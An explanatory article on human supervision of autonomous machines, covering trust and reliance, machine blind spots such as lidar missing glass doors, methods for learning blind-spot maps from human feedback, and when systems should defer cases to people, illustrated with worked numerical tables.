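# Supervising autonomous machines: when to trust them and when to watch for what they miss

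## What the supervisor has to balance

In supervisory control, a person called the supervisor gives a machine a task, watches it and may step in, while the machine does the moment-to-moment work by itself. A computer reads the sensors and works the motors or valves. Pilots are supervisors while the autopilot flies, as are operators of power stations and warehouse robots and, more recently, people who use software agents to write code or answer mail.

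The idea grew out of space flight. A signal to a distant spacecraft can take minutes to hours, too long for anyone on the ground to steer it. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that people on the ground set the goals and the onboard computer work out the movements. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) recounts this history for the US Army, whose air-defence crews had by then become supervisors too.

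Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five roles: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. For someone who runs a delivery robot in a hospital, planning means deciding which deliveries matter this morning and which corridors are off limits. Teaching means entering the destinations and a speed limit. The supervisor then monitors the robot to decide whether to step in, and intervenes if it gets stuck behind a trolley. Learning means noticing that it always gets stuck there and sending it another way next week. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, add that the roles run at different speeds. Monitoring repeats at very short intervals, with small adjustments along the way. An intervention sends the supervisor back to teaching, since a robot just pulled out of a dead end needs new instructions. Learning feeds back into planning only over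 a long period. They also point out that the job is hard even when nothing breaks, because one person cannot be aware of everything that happens in such a system at once and so has to choose where to look.

### Handing over the choice of actions

Under delegated autonomy, the machine chooses and carries out actions without approval of each one. Under manual control, the person works the controls and sees the result directly. An advisory system recommends actions and leaves the person to act. Shared autonomy combines the person's commands with the machine's assistance during the task. Manual controls and advice do nothing unless someone uses them, but a machine with delegated autonomy keeps acting when nobody is paying attention, and its mistakes take effect unless the supervisor happens to look in time.

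Many levels of automation lie between fully manual and fully automatic control. Sheridan's ten-level scale, which Hawley and colleagues reprint, starts with a computer that offers no help. At level four the computer suggests one action, at level five it carries out that suggestion if the operator approves, and at level six it gives the operator a limited time to veto. From level seven it acts first and reports afterwards, with less and less duty to report, until at level ten it ignores the operator altogether. Delegated autonomy begins at about level six, where the computer acts unless the operator objects, and stops short of level ten, where a supervisor has nothing to do.

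A single number doesn't show how the level of automation differs between a machine's functions, though. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) grades four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The hospital robot may map the building and steer without help while a nurse chooses every destination. The separation matters for supervision because a gap in the information affects every later function. If a wall is missing from the map, a route planner can work flawlessly and still plan a route through that wall.

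### Trust and reliance

Whether the supervisor leaves the machine alone depends partly on trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, treat trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that the machine will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving the machine to act, or following its advice, whatever the person believes about it.

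How much people rely on a machine often differs from how much they trust it. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automatic mode and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, a supervisor of twelve robots cannot watch them all, so they rely on most of them most of the time, though they may trust none of them very much. It is therefore hard to infer what someone thought of a machine from a log of how seldom they stepped in, or to predict what they will do at a busy moment from a questionnaire about trust.

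Trust saves the operator effort. Without it, according to Sheridan and Hennessy, the operator spends much more time checking low-level functions, and beyond some point prefers to do the task by hand, which is then more efficient. They stress that behaviour depends on how trustworthy the operator *perceives* the system to be. An operator who distrusts a trustworthy machine will check it as much as an untrustworthy one.

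A supervisor can rely on a machine too much or too little, errors that Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named misuse and disuse. Misuse, or over-reliance, is letting the machine act when it is wrong. In one of Lee and See's examples, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew did not intervene before it ran aground. Disuse, or under-reliance, is checking or overruling the machine when it is right. Lee and See also describe paper mills where some operators rejected the automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

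Inexperienced operators may trust a machine too little or too much. Sheridan and Hennessy expect novices to distrust a new system, but they also cite an experiment in which relatively inexperienced operators handed a task to a computer algorithm despite readily available evidence that they could do it better and faster themselves.

According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse because designers often forget how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose one case in a thousand is a real fault, and an alarm detects 99% of real faults but also sounds in 5% of the cases where nothing is wrong. In 100,000 cases, the alarm sounds for 99 of the 100 faults and for 4,995 harmless cases, so only about one alarm in fifty is genuine. An operator who learns to ignore that alarm is responding reasonably to experience, but will still miss the real fault. Parasuraman and Riley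 use the word "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a function without regard to how this affects the people left in charge of it, and they hold that abuse promotes both of the operator's errors.

### What the machine can report and what it cannot

A supervisor's job would be fairly easy if the machine always signaled trouble, and often it can. *UNSEEN* (Faraci, Camurri and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that navigates by a single front-facing camera, which becomes much less reliable with motion blur, poor texture and changes of light. The drone's software computes its position and a sparse map six times a second, attaches an uncertainty to each, and plans a path that makes progress while keeping the estimates accurate. In the earlier *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017), a small quadrotor and a model car went slowly wherever the estimated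 uncertainty was high, without any hand-written safety rule.

A machine's estimates of its own uncertainty can greatly improve its performance. In *Uncertainty-Aware Gaussian Map for Vision-Language Navigation* (2026), an agent that follows written directions through a building reached its goal in 10 of 10 visually complex scenes when it could use its uncertainty estimates, and in 2 of 10 when the researchers set them to zero. In simple scenes, it succeeded in all 10 either way. The sample is small, but the drop in complex scenes is large, and performance fell step by step as the researchers scaled the estimates down.

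Glass poses a different kind of problem. Many mobile robots map their surroundings with lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their return. A pulse may pass straight through a pane, and *GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the obstacle is then missing from the robot's map. Suppose two robots are in the same corridor, which ends in a glass door. One has a blurred camera image and matches few landmarks, so its position estimate becomes less certain and a controller like the one from 2017 slows it down. The other has a clean lidar scan that misses the door. Its map shows open floor and its estimates have little uncertainty, so it keeps driving.

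The glass door is a blind spot, a class of situations in which the machine errs because its inputs or its model lack something that matters, so its confidence gives no warning. This definition builds on *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018), which studies machines trained in simulators. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car whose simulator contained no ambulances. On a real road with an ambulance close by, the car confidently keeps driving when it should pull over. In the paper's formal definition, a state as the machine represents it is a blind spot if the machine's chosen action would be unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that produce that representation.

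This also explains why confidence is no help. The machine computes everything from its readings. If a corridor with a glass door and the same corridor without one give identical readings, then the route, the speed and the confidence score come out identical too. Better arithmetic on those readings cannot pull the two apart. (Real glass is less tidy than this. Guo and colleagues note that a pane sometimes reflects the pulse or returns a weak echo, and a robot may then get a hint.)

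A blind spot is specific to a set of inputs, and another sensor can remove it. *Application of an adapted FMEA framework for robot-inclusivity of built environments* reports robot tests in which the user's screen showed glass railings and full-height glass doors as accessible floor, so users could pick those places as destinations. The robot still avoided collisions because its ultrasonic sensors detected the glass at close range, but those readings apparently never reached the screen. A supervisor who monitors the robot by looking at the map can therefore miss obstacles that the robot detects.

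A machine can report one kind of uncertainty well and still not account for others. The off-road vehicle in *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (2026) adjusts its speed to its uncertainty about how it will move over the ground, and it did so sensibly on a wide range of terrain. But at a creek it stopped and reversed because lidar reflections on the water had put a nonexistent deep ditch into its map. Its uncertainty about its own motion did not cover this mapping error, which anyone standing on the bank could have spotted.

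So the supervisor has to judge the machine's reports about itself as well as its work. According to the 2017 paper, overly optimistic uncertainty estimates can lead to catastrophic failure, and overly pessimistic ones can make a robot too cautious to be useful. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) proposes that robots show bystanders their uncertainty through movement, pausing and making searching turns when perception is poor and moving smoothly and without hesitation when it is good. This would work well for the blurred camera, but at the glass door the robot would still move without hesitation, wrongly indicating good perception.

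### Why average reliability is not enough

Delegating frees the supervisor's attention only if the supervisor leaves the machine alone most of the time, which a good average record justifies. But the supervisor is also needed for the rare situations that the machine gets wrong without warning, and the average record provides very little information about those.

A machine's average success rate changes little with how it handles rare situations. Let *p* be the share of runs that involve the rare situation, and let *r* and *q* be the machine's success rates in ordinary runs and in rare ones. The average is (1 − *p*)*r* + *pq*. If, for illustration, *p* is 1% and *r* is 99.9%, the average is 99.9% when the machine handles every rare case correctly and 98.9% when it fails every one. A supervisor who looks only at the average would struggle to tell these two machines apart. Ramakrishnan and colleagues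 add that one unacceptable action proves that a state is a blind spot, but no number of acceptable actions can prove it safe, because the dangerous variant may not have come up yet.

Hawley and colleagues report that in both Gulf wars the Patriot air-defence missile system successfully engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode with operators monitoring. It also engaged friendly forces an unacceptable number of times, which they attribute to the system misclassifying radar tracks. An operator could not have predicted how Patriot would classify an allied aircraft from the number of missiles it had destroyed.

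Telling a supervisor to trust the machine more, or to trust it less, is therefore incomplete advice. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the hospital robot makes 1,000 runs, ten of which pass a new glass partition. It fails on all ten of those and on one in a thousand of the rest. Watching a run takes one minute of the supervisor's time and a failure takes sixty, but watching always prevents a failure.

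| What the supervisor does | Minutes spent watching | Minutes lost to failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches no runs | 0 | 659 | 659 |
| Watches every run | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Watches half the runs, chosen at random | 500 | 330 | 830 |
| Watches only the ten runs past the glass | 10 | 59 | 69 |
| Watches five of those ten and nothing else | 5 | 359 | 364 |

A supervisor who fully trusts the machine does nothing to prevent the damage from the glass. One who fully distrusts it spends 990 of 1,000 minutes watching runs that almost never go wrong. The choice between these two depends on the stakes, since watching everything would beat watching nothing if a failure wasted two hours instead of one. Trusting every run moderately only gives a result between the two. Watching by situation does far better than any of these, and it still does better when the supervisor recognises only half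 of the dangerous runs. The table also overstates the benefit of constant watching, because real people miss some failures. A long stretch without failures makes them complacent, which Lisanne Bainbridge counted among the ironies of automation in 1983.

Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Trust can be well calibrated on average and still be wrong in almost every case that matters, so they add two more terms. Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates good performance from bad, and specificity is whether the person trusts a particular function at a particular moment or the machine as a whole. The hospital supervisor needs high trust in the robot's steering and its map of the old wing, but almost none in its map of the corridor with the partition.

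There is some evidence that a general readiness to trust does not make someone a worse supervisor. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a questionnaire meant to measure complacency detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, though this needs more research. This is one surprising result, so it is only weak evidence against the idea that the most suspicious person makes the best supervisor.

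The low totals in the table depend on the supervisor knowing which runs pass the glass. The robot cannot identify those ten runs, because they look like all the others to its lidar, but a supervisor who walked past the builders on Monday can. This is private information, which is relevant information that the supervisor knows or sees and the machine lacks. A minute of watching is most useful where the supervisor has some.

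## Finding out what the machine cannot perceive

A blind spot can arise in three ways. The machine's sensors may fail to register something that matters. They may register it, but the machine's model may have no feature for it (a feature is any property of a situation that the machine can base a decision on). Or nobody may have given the machine information its sensors can't detect, such as a recent change, local knowledge or what the user wants.

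Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, relies on cameras alone, and glare can degrade them. Tesla added software to detect when the cameras are degraded and warn the driver. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, identifies nine incidents, one of them fatal, in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, the system either did not detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash, so the self-check failed along with the cameras. Tesla's analysis found that a newer version of the check might have affected three of the nine incidents. This is not a final finding, and NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026.

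The self-driving car whose simulator contained no ambulances has a different problem. In *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020), the car's model represents an ambulance and a big white car identically. Its camera may capture the ambulance clearly, and a sharper one would not change how the model represents it.

A machine can fail because it lacks a fact. Suppose a hospital ward moves to another floor overnight and nobody updates the delivery robot's list of destinations. The robot's lidar works and its software can store the new address, but it still takes the blood samples to an empty room. Similarly, a nurse who wants deliveries left at the desk because the patients are asleep has to tell the robot.

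A supervisor who finds a cluster of errors should work out what caused it, because some causes take much more effort to fix than others. A missing fact may take a minute to type in. A missing feature usually needs new training, and a sensor that misses glass or fails in glare may need a second sensor beside it. Until the engineers fix the problem, the supervisor has to watch the situations where the errors occur.

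### Why the supervisor needs a suspect zone

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. It flags 12 of the errors because its confidence was low, but the other 8 lie in a blind spot. The supervisor has time to check 100 decisions and recognises every error among those they check.

| Which 100 decisions the supervisor checks | Blind-spot errors found, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| 100 chosen at random | 0.8 on average |
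| The 100 with the lowest confidence | 0 |
| A suspect zone of 100 that holds 6 of the errors | 6 |

A random check of this size finds none of the eight blind-spot errors about 43% of the time, and the supervisor would have to check 750 decisions at random to find six on average. Checking the least confident decisions finds only the 12 errors that the machine has already flagged. Checking the suspect zone works far better, but only because the supervisor picked the right one, so most of the work is in finding a zone worth suspecting. A zone picked on a false hunch may hold no blind-spot errors, and even the good zone leaves two outside it.

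### Learning the zone from human feedback

The 2018 paper by Ramakrishnan and colleagues that defined blind spots also introduced a method for finding them from a person's feedback. An agent (a program that chooses actions) first learns its task in a simulator. Then, in the real world, it gets feedback from a person who can distinguish situations that look alike to the agent. The method uses this feedback to build a map of how likely each state, as the agent represents it, is to be a blind spot. It doesn't try to teach the agent the right action, because an agent that can't tell an ambulance from a white car would pull over for both or for neither.

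The method assumes that blind spots correlate with something the agent does perceive. An agent with no feature for ambulances may still detect a vehicle's size and colour, so the map can mark "large white vehicle nearby" as suspect. If ambulances came in every size and colour, the map could not use those features to locate the blind spot.

The human can give feedback by correcting the agent while it acts or by demonstrating the task while it observes. Both produce noisy labels. The agent may receive both "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels for the same state, because it can represent two different real situations as one state. Demonstrations add another kind of noise, since they only show that the human acted differently from how the agent would have, and both actions can be acceptable.

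A simple majority vote would mark nearly every state safe, because acceptable labels are much more common. Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead use an algorithm that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It starts with each state's average label as a first guess at whether the state is safe, and estimates from this how often safe states and blind spots get misleading labels. It then uses those error rates to revise the guess, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. For corrections, the researchers also build in the rule that a safe state never gets an "unacceptable" label.

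A classifier then predicts which unlabelled states are blind spots. Because blind spots are rare, a classifier could score well by labelling every state safe, so the researchers repeat the blind-spot examples in its training data. Afterwards they set the alarm threshold so that the share of states flagged matches the share of blind spots in the training data. When the agent reaches a flagged state, it asks the human what to do, takes that action and carries on.

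### What the two games showed

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on modified versions of two video games, with a program standing in for the human. In Catcher, a paddle moves along the bottom of the screen to catch falling fruit. The agent trained only with good fruit, but in the "real" game some of the fruit on the right side was bad, and the agent lost 100 points for being directly under a bad fruit. Its input did not include the type of fruit. In Flappy Bird, a bird flies through gaps between pipes, and the agent learned to fly high as it approached them. The real game had copper pipes, and the agent lost 100 points for flying high near them, but it could not distinguish copper from steel.

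The demonstrations contained almost nothing about what to do near bad fruit, because a demonstrator who plays well keeps away from it. Corrections came from wherever the agent went, which was much nearer the danger. The researchers scored the Catcher maps with F1, which combines the share of blind spots a map finds with the share of its alarms that are right, and is 1 for a perfect map. When the overseer objected only to dangerous actions, maps built from corrections scored 0.64 on states the agent had seen, while maps built from demonstrations scored at most 0.21. Maps built from feedback on randomly chosen states, which is not how people give feedback, scored above 0.8.

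The Flappy Bird results, again with the lenient overseer, show how useful the maps were for deciding when to ask:

| How the agent decides when to ask | Share of moments it asks | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0% | −316 |
| Map from demonstrations, after a review of each mismatch | 5% | −373 |
| Map from demonstrations, every mismatch counted as a warning | 23% | −186 |
| Map from corrections | 14% | −125 |
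| Always asks | 100% | 13 |

With corrections, the agent closed about 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, and it asked only one time in seven. It still crashed or flew into danger often enough to end with a score far below zero. With reviewed demonstrations, the agent did worse than with no map. The review had correctly marked the early part of the flight as safe, so the agent didn't ask there. It then flew high into a region that no demonstration had covered.

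Corrections leave their own gap, which the 2020 paper describes. Because the overseer steers the agent away before it gets into real danger, the agent never receives labels for the most dangerous states. If it later starts a task close to one, its map has no information about that region. The researchers address this by predicting where the agent would have gone next and extending the warning to those states. They also point out that corrections require constant supervision, and that real people react late, which makes it unclear which action they objected to.

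A better map of blind spots can lead to worse behaviour. In one Catcher experiment from 2020, the demonstrator took acceptable actions instead of the best ones, and this variety raised the algorithm's accuracy at sorting labelled states from 48% to 93%. But the algorithm also estimated that blind spots were rarer, so the agent asked for help in 15% of moments instead of 29%, and its reward fell from 45 to −10. The threshold for asking therefore needs as much care as the map, and it should be lower where errors are much worse than extra questions.

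All of this evidence comes from small games with simulated overseers that never tire or misjudge an action, so it is more reliable on what each kind of feedback leaves out than on any particular number.

### When the human has blind spots too

The 2018 method treats the human as a reliable judge. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption. In its driving example, the real highway has both trucks and ambulances. The agent has trained among trucks but never encountered an ambulance, while the human recognises ambulances but has only driven on roads without large vehicles.

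The method first looks for features that the human uses and the agent has learned to ignore. It fits a simple model that predicts the human's actions from everything the agent can perceive. It then removes the features outside the agent's own set one at a time, as long as the predictions get no worse. Whatever remains is a feature that the agent was missing. (A robot can also infer a missing feature from a user's corrections while the two share control.)

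The method next assigns fault when the human and the agent would act differently. If a missing feature is present, such as an ambulance in the next lane, the disagreement counts as a blind spot of the agent. Otherwise, it counts as a blind spot of the human. The method also checks the simulator, where it assumes the agent acts optimally, for situations in which the human's predicted action would be much worse than the agent's, and counts these as human blind spots. Two classifiers then estimate the probability of a blind spot for the agent and for the human. Control goes to the one with the lower probability, or to the agent if they tie.

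In both Catcher and a simulated three-lane highway, this rule did almost as well as the best possible hand-off and much better than the agent or the human alone. The search for missing features was essential. The researchers had made the trees green in the simulator and red in the real world, a difference that is irrelevant to driving. Without the search, the method treated red trees as a sign of danger and always gave the human control.

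The method has two practical limits. It recognises only what the agent can partly perceive. Ramakrishnan and colleagues say that if a noisy feature picks up 30% of ambulances, the agent can learn to hand over in those cases. The method also assumes that the agent and the supervisor are never blind to the same thing. A very clean glass door may fool both the robot and the supervisor, and comparing their choices would then show no disagreement to learn from.

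### Error patterns in current models

In much of the work from 2025 and 2026, researchers start with a model's known errors and look for what they have in common. They search for slices, which are groups of cases that share a property, with high error rates. Such a slice is a good place to look for a blind spot, but it isn't always one, since the model's confidence may be low there.

These methods now produce many more candidates than a person could. *ProbeLLM* (2026) automatically searches for questions that language models get wrong and groups the failures into clusters. Models with higher error rates also had more clusters (a correlation of 0.86), which suggests that weaker models fail in more ways. *CB-SLICE* (2026) aims for slices that each contain only one kind of failure, because a broad group such as "men with blond hair" can hide several. There is less evidence for robots and cars.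 *GH-ESD* (2025) extends the search to finding and outlining objects within a picture, and notes that existing benchmarks mostly test whole-image labelling, using simplified misleading cues.

When researchers test many properties of the examples, some will be linked to higher error rates by chance. To check for this, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, take a property such as "the question is long", shuffle its yes/no labels at random across the examples, and measure the difference in error rates that still appears. A property passes only if its real labels give a larger difference than the shuffled ones, and a similar difference appears on examples the researchers had set aside. In a test with 160 questions about linked tables, the model got 65% wrong when the answer needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% wrong otherwise, and this property passed easily.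 On part of a public benchmark, 20 of 34 properties initially showed a difference of at least ten points. Only one had a larger difference than the shuffled labels produced, and its difference shrank from 36 points to 5 on the examples set aside.

The check is strict, so small audits often miss real differences. In simulations with 115 to 160 examples, Repantis and colleagues confirmed a real difference of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to reach roughly 36 to 47 points before they confirmed it four times out of five. An audit of this size that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that nothing is there. The procedure also cannot find a pattern that nobody proposed.

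A confirmed pattern only helps if the supervisor can use it. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, taught 20 people descriptions of a language model's strengths and weaknesses and asked them before and after whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions. Eighteen got better at predicting its failures, but results varied widely by topic. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied descriptions to questions they didn't fit. The participants were mostly doctoral students in the field and their friends, and they saw the same questions twice, so the average gain may not carry over to other supervisors.

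Stringham and colleagues also found that failure patterns are specific to each model, so a new version calls for a new search. They compared two models, both now old, on 4,900 school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5-turbo got at least a third of its answers wrong on five types of problem, while GPT-4o did so on one. A supervisor who had memorised the five types would have been wrongly suspicious of GPT-4o on most of them.

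### What a supervisor can do without an algorithm

The simplest source is the log of overrides and incidents. These need to be compared as rates for each place or type of task, because busy places collect more of both. Suppose staff overrode the hospital robot 12 times in the main corridor and 5 times at the loading dock last month. If it made 900 runs through the corridor and 20 past the dock, the rates are 1.3% and 25%, so the dock is the place to suspect. The supervisor can then apply the idea of setting examples aside by checking whether the dock stands out again in next month's log.

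An override log records corrections, so it has the same gaps they do. If staff always take over before the robot reaches the dock's steel ramp, the log can't show what the robot would do there. Some overrides reflect a person's habits rather than a mistake by the machine. The log also leaves out failures that nobody noticed, and a supervisor can estimate those only by other means, such as inserting faults on purpose. Incident logs depend on someone recording the right details. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the regulator believes this may have led to under-reporting.

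Testing under changed conditions doesn't require waiting for an incident. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three cars at 40 km/h towards a mannequin crossing the road in the dark, and varied its clothing and the street lighting. This is how much each car slowed, on average, with the lighting that US authorities recommend for crosswalks:

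| Car | Black clothing | White clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips on limbs and joints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Honda and the Mazda did not slow for the strips under any lighting. Strips on the joints help human drivers because they make the movement easy to recognise as a person walking. A driver supervising one of these cars would therefore spot this pedestrian early and might well expect the car to do the same, but how easily a person sees something is a poor guide to whether the machine detects it.

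The usual tests had not revealed the problem. IIHS, the insurers' institute that ran the study, had rated the Honda "advanced" in its night-time evaluation, in which the mannequins wear black shirts and blue trousers (*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, 2025). Kidd and Spivey warn that standard mannequins may encourage manufacturers to design for the mannequin. Their study covers three models from 2023 with at most three trials per condition, and they don't know why the strips had this effect. Later tests by the motoring organisation AAA suggest that the problem is real but varies between cars. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that cars avoided 60% of night-time impacts in 2025, up from none in 2019, but that the effects of high-visibility clothing ranged from improving avoidance to preventing the system from detecting the pedestrian at all.

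A test only covers the conditions that someone thought to vary, and people with local knowledge can suggest others. A road worker could have told the testers that people on the road at night wear reflective strips. In the hospital, the porters know which doors stand open in summer, and the builders know where the new glass is. They are also the best source for facts that no sensor could supply, such as which ward has moved. But they know the place much better than they know the machine. If you ask a porter where the robot might fail, they will probably name the spots that are awkward for people, like the narrow lift, and leave out a mirrored wall that has never troubled anyone. It is more useful to ask what has changed lately and what people wear, carry and leave lying about, and then test how the robot handles those things.

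## Deciding which tasks to hand over

A supervisor who knows roughly where a machine is weak must still decide which tasks to give it. John Lee and Neville Moray gave the best-known account of this choice in 1994, arguing that operators hand over a task when their trust in the machine exceeds their confidence in doing it themselves.

The account grew out of experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, where operators could control the process by hand or use any of three automatic controllers. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) had operators rate their trust and their self-confidence as they worked. These two ratings, together with each operator's general leaning for or against automation, accounted for between 61% and 87% of the variation in how much they used the controllers.

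That describes behaviour well but is poor advice, because people often misjudge their own skill. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reviews one experiment in which people's self-confidence influenced their use of automation but did not reflect their competence. In another, people who did badly by hand were no more likely to use the automation than people who did well. Such misjudgements can have serious consequences. *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) reports that when disturbances made the plant hard to control by hand, very few operators switched to automatic control. The rest kept manual control even when it led to a catastrophic failure. When faults made automatic control impossible, operators did switch to manual.

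The rule doesn't always predict behaviour either. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) had 80 students sort good products from faulty ones by the length of bars on a screen. The task was set so that a student working alone would get about 80% right. Half the students had an aid that was right 90% of the time, and half had one that was right 70% of the time. By the rule, students should have followed the better aid and ignored the worse one. Instead, they relied too little on the better aid and still used the worse one, which pulled them towards its mistakes. Trust was related to reliance, but self-confidence had no effect on it. Telling students after each decision whether they had been right helped them use the better aid but did not stop them using the worse one. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat the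 aid as a teammate whose opinion should count for something. Patton attributes the result to individual differences, and found in three further experiments that people used automation more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence.

Operators need to compare their trust in the machine with their confidence in themselves separately for each kind of case. Overall averages are not enough, even if accurate, because an operator may still do better than the machine in some kinds of case.

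### Comparing human and machine case by case

In machine learning, "learning to defer" means training a system to make that comparison itself and pass some cases to a human. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, set out the best possible rule when every error is equally bad and the human's time is free. The system defers to the human when

P(*h* = *y* | *x*) > max P(*y* = *k* | *x*)

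Here *x* is everything the system receives about the case, *y* is the correct answer and *h* is the human's answer. P means "the probability that", and the vertical bar means "given". The left side is the human's chance of being right, averaged over all cases that give the system the same input *x*. On the right, *k* stands for each possible answer, and "max" means the highest of their probabilities. If the system's probabilities are accurate, the right side is its chance of being right when it gives the answer it rates most likely.

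A machine's low confidence is not enough reason to hand a case to a person, because the case may be even harder for the person. Suppose software sorts a hospital's incoming letters into urgent, routine and misdirected. Its best guess for one letter is "urgent", with a probability of 55%. The clerk gets 80% of letters like it right, so the letter goes to the clerk. If the software were 95% sure, it would keep the letter. It would also keep a badly smudged letter about which it was only 55% sure if the clerk got just half of such letters right.

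Asking an expert usually takes up their time. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) accounts for this with a fee, so asking is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected loss by more than the fee. If a wrongly sorted letter wastes 60 minutes and a clerk needs 6 minutes to read one, the clerk has to be more than ten percentage points more likely than the machine to be right. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), experts have limited capacity, so the fee depends on how busy they are. A clerk with forty letters waiting should get only those where their judgement adds most.

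The system also has to estimate how good the human is. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* distinguishes settings where the system learns how every option would have turned out from settings where it learns this only for the option it chose. In the second kind, software that never passes handwritten letters to the clerk gets no evidence about how well the clerk reads handwriting, so a wrong first estimate can last a long time.

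### Why the system cannot always know when to defer

Nalisnick and colleagues ask how detailed the system's model of the human must be. Any practical system sorts cases into groups and uses one estimate of the human's accuracy for each group. They assume these estimates are calibrated, meaning each equals the human's true average accuracy in that group. They then prove that the system makes the best possible choices if and only if no group mixes cases the human should take with cases the machine should keep.

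The proof works by looking at one group at a time. Within a group, the estimate of the human's accuracy is a single number. The machine's confidence is also a single number, because the grouping takes the machine's output into account. The system therefore makes the same choice for every case in the group. If the human is better on all of them, the human's average is higher than the machine's confidence, and the system correctly defers. If the machine is better on all of them, it correctly keeps them. In a mixed group, the one choice has to be wrong for some cases, and each wrong choice costs the difference between the two parties' chances of being right. The total loss can be zero only if there are no mixed groups. (The proof sets aside exact ties.)

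Suppose the software assigns a 70% probability to its answer being right for each of 100 letters. The clerk gets 95% of the 50 typed letters right and 55% of the 50 handwritten ones, an average of 75%. If the software treats the letters as one group, it passes them all to the clerk, who gets 75 right. If it separates typed from handwritten letters, it passes on only the typed ones and handles the rest itself, and the expected number right rises to 82.5.

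The software can make this split because it receives an image of the letter. It could not if the difference lay in something only the clerk knows, such as which clinics closed last week. Nalisnick and colleagues call this kind of information *z*. For the same input *x*, the clerk may be far more accurate than the machine under one value of *z* and less accurate under another, but the system can use only the clerk's average accuracy over *z*. The system matches the ideal choice only if, for every *x*, the clerk's accuracy is always above or always below the machine's confidence, whatever the value of *z*. Otherwise, some loss remains that training on *x* cannot remove.

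This is awkward for learning to defer, because humans are often kept involved for information the machine lacks. If a machine already made the best possible use of *x*, a human could beat it only by knowing something more. Nalisnick and colleagues also point out that when both have the same information, a more expert human has to be modelled in more detail. Eventually the model captures so much of the human's judgement that the human may no longer be necessary.

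The argument about deferral rests on the proof. The paper's main experiments instead test a formula that combines the human's answer with the machine's probabilities. In one, a machine classified photographs of skin lesions, while a simulated human knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location on the body. The combined predictions were best when the machine's confidence was best calibrated. This no longer held when the simulated human worked from the same photograph, because the formula counted the same evidence twice. The researchers found the same problem with labels from 145 real people who had looked at the same everyday photographs as the machine. They conclude that combining answers suits a team better than deferral does when the human and the machine have very different information. But the formula needs the human to answer every case, which uses up the time that delegation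 should save.

*To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of how deferral wastes information. Suppose there are four possible answers, and finding the right one takes two yes-or-no facts, one from the patient's vital signs and one from what the patient tells the doctor. The machine has only the first fact and the doctor uses only the second, so each can narrow the answers to two, and the system is right half the time whichever of them it picks. If the doctor passes the second fact to the machine, the machine can be right every time. Pugnana and colleagues therefore propose that systems ask people for missing information as well as for verdicts. Their system still decides when to ask from its input *x*, so it can overlook a case in which nothing in *x* suggests that a fact is missing.

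### The hidden tenth

Suppose a machine gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and a human would get 800 right. In 100 of the cases, the machine lacks an important fact and is right only 20 times. Nothing in its inputs distinguishes these cases from the others, so it reports 90% confidence in all 1,000. The human can recognise these 100 cases, and is right 80% of the time both in them and in the other 900.

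| Who decides | Right in the 900 ordinary cases | Right in the 100 hidden cases | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human decides everything | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| The machine decides everything | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| The machine defers by the rule above | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| The human takes over the hidden cases | 880 | 80 | 960 |

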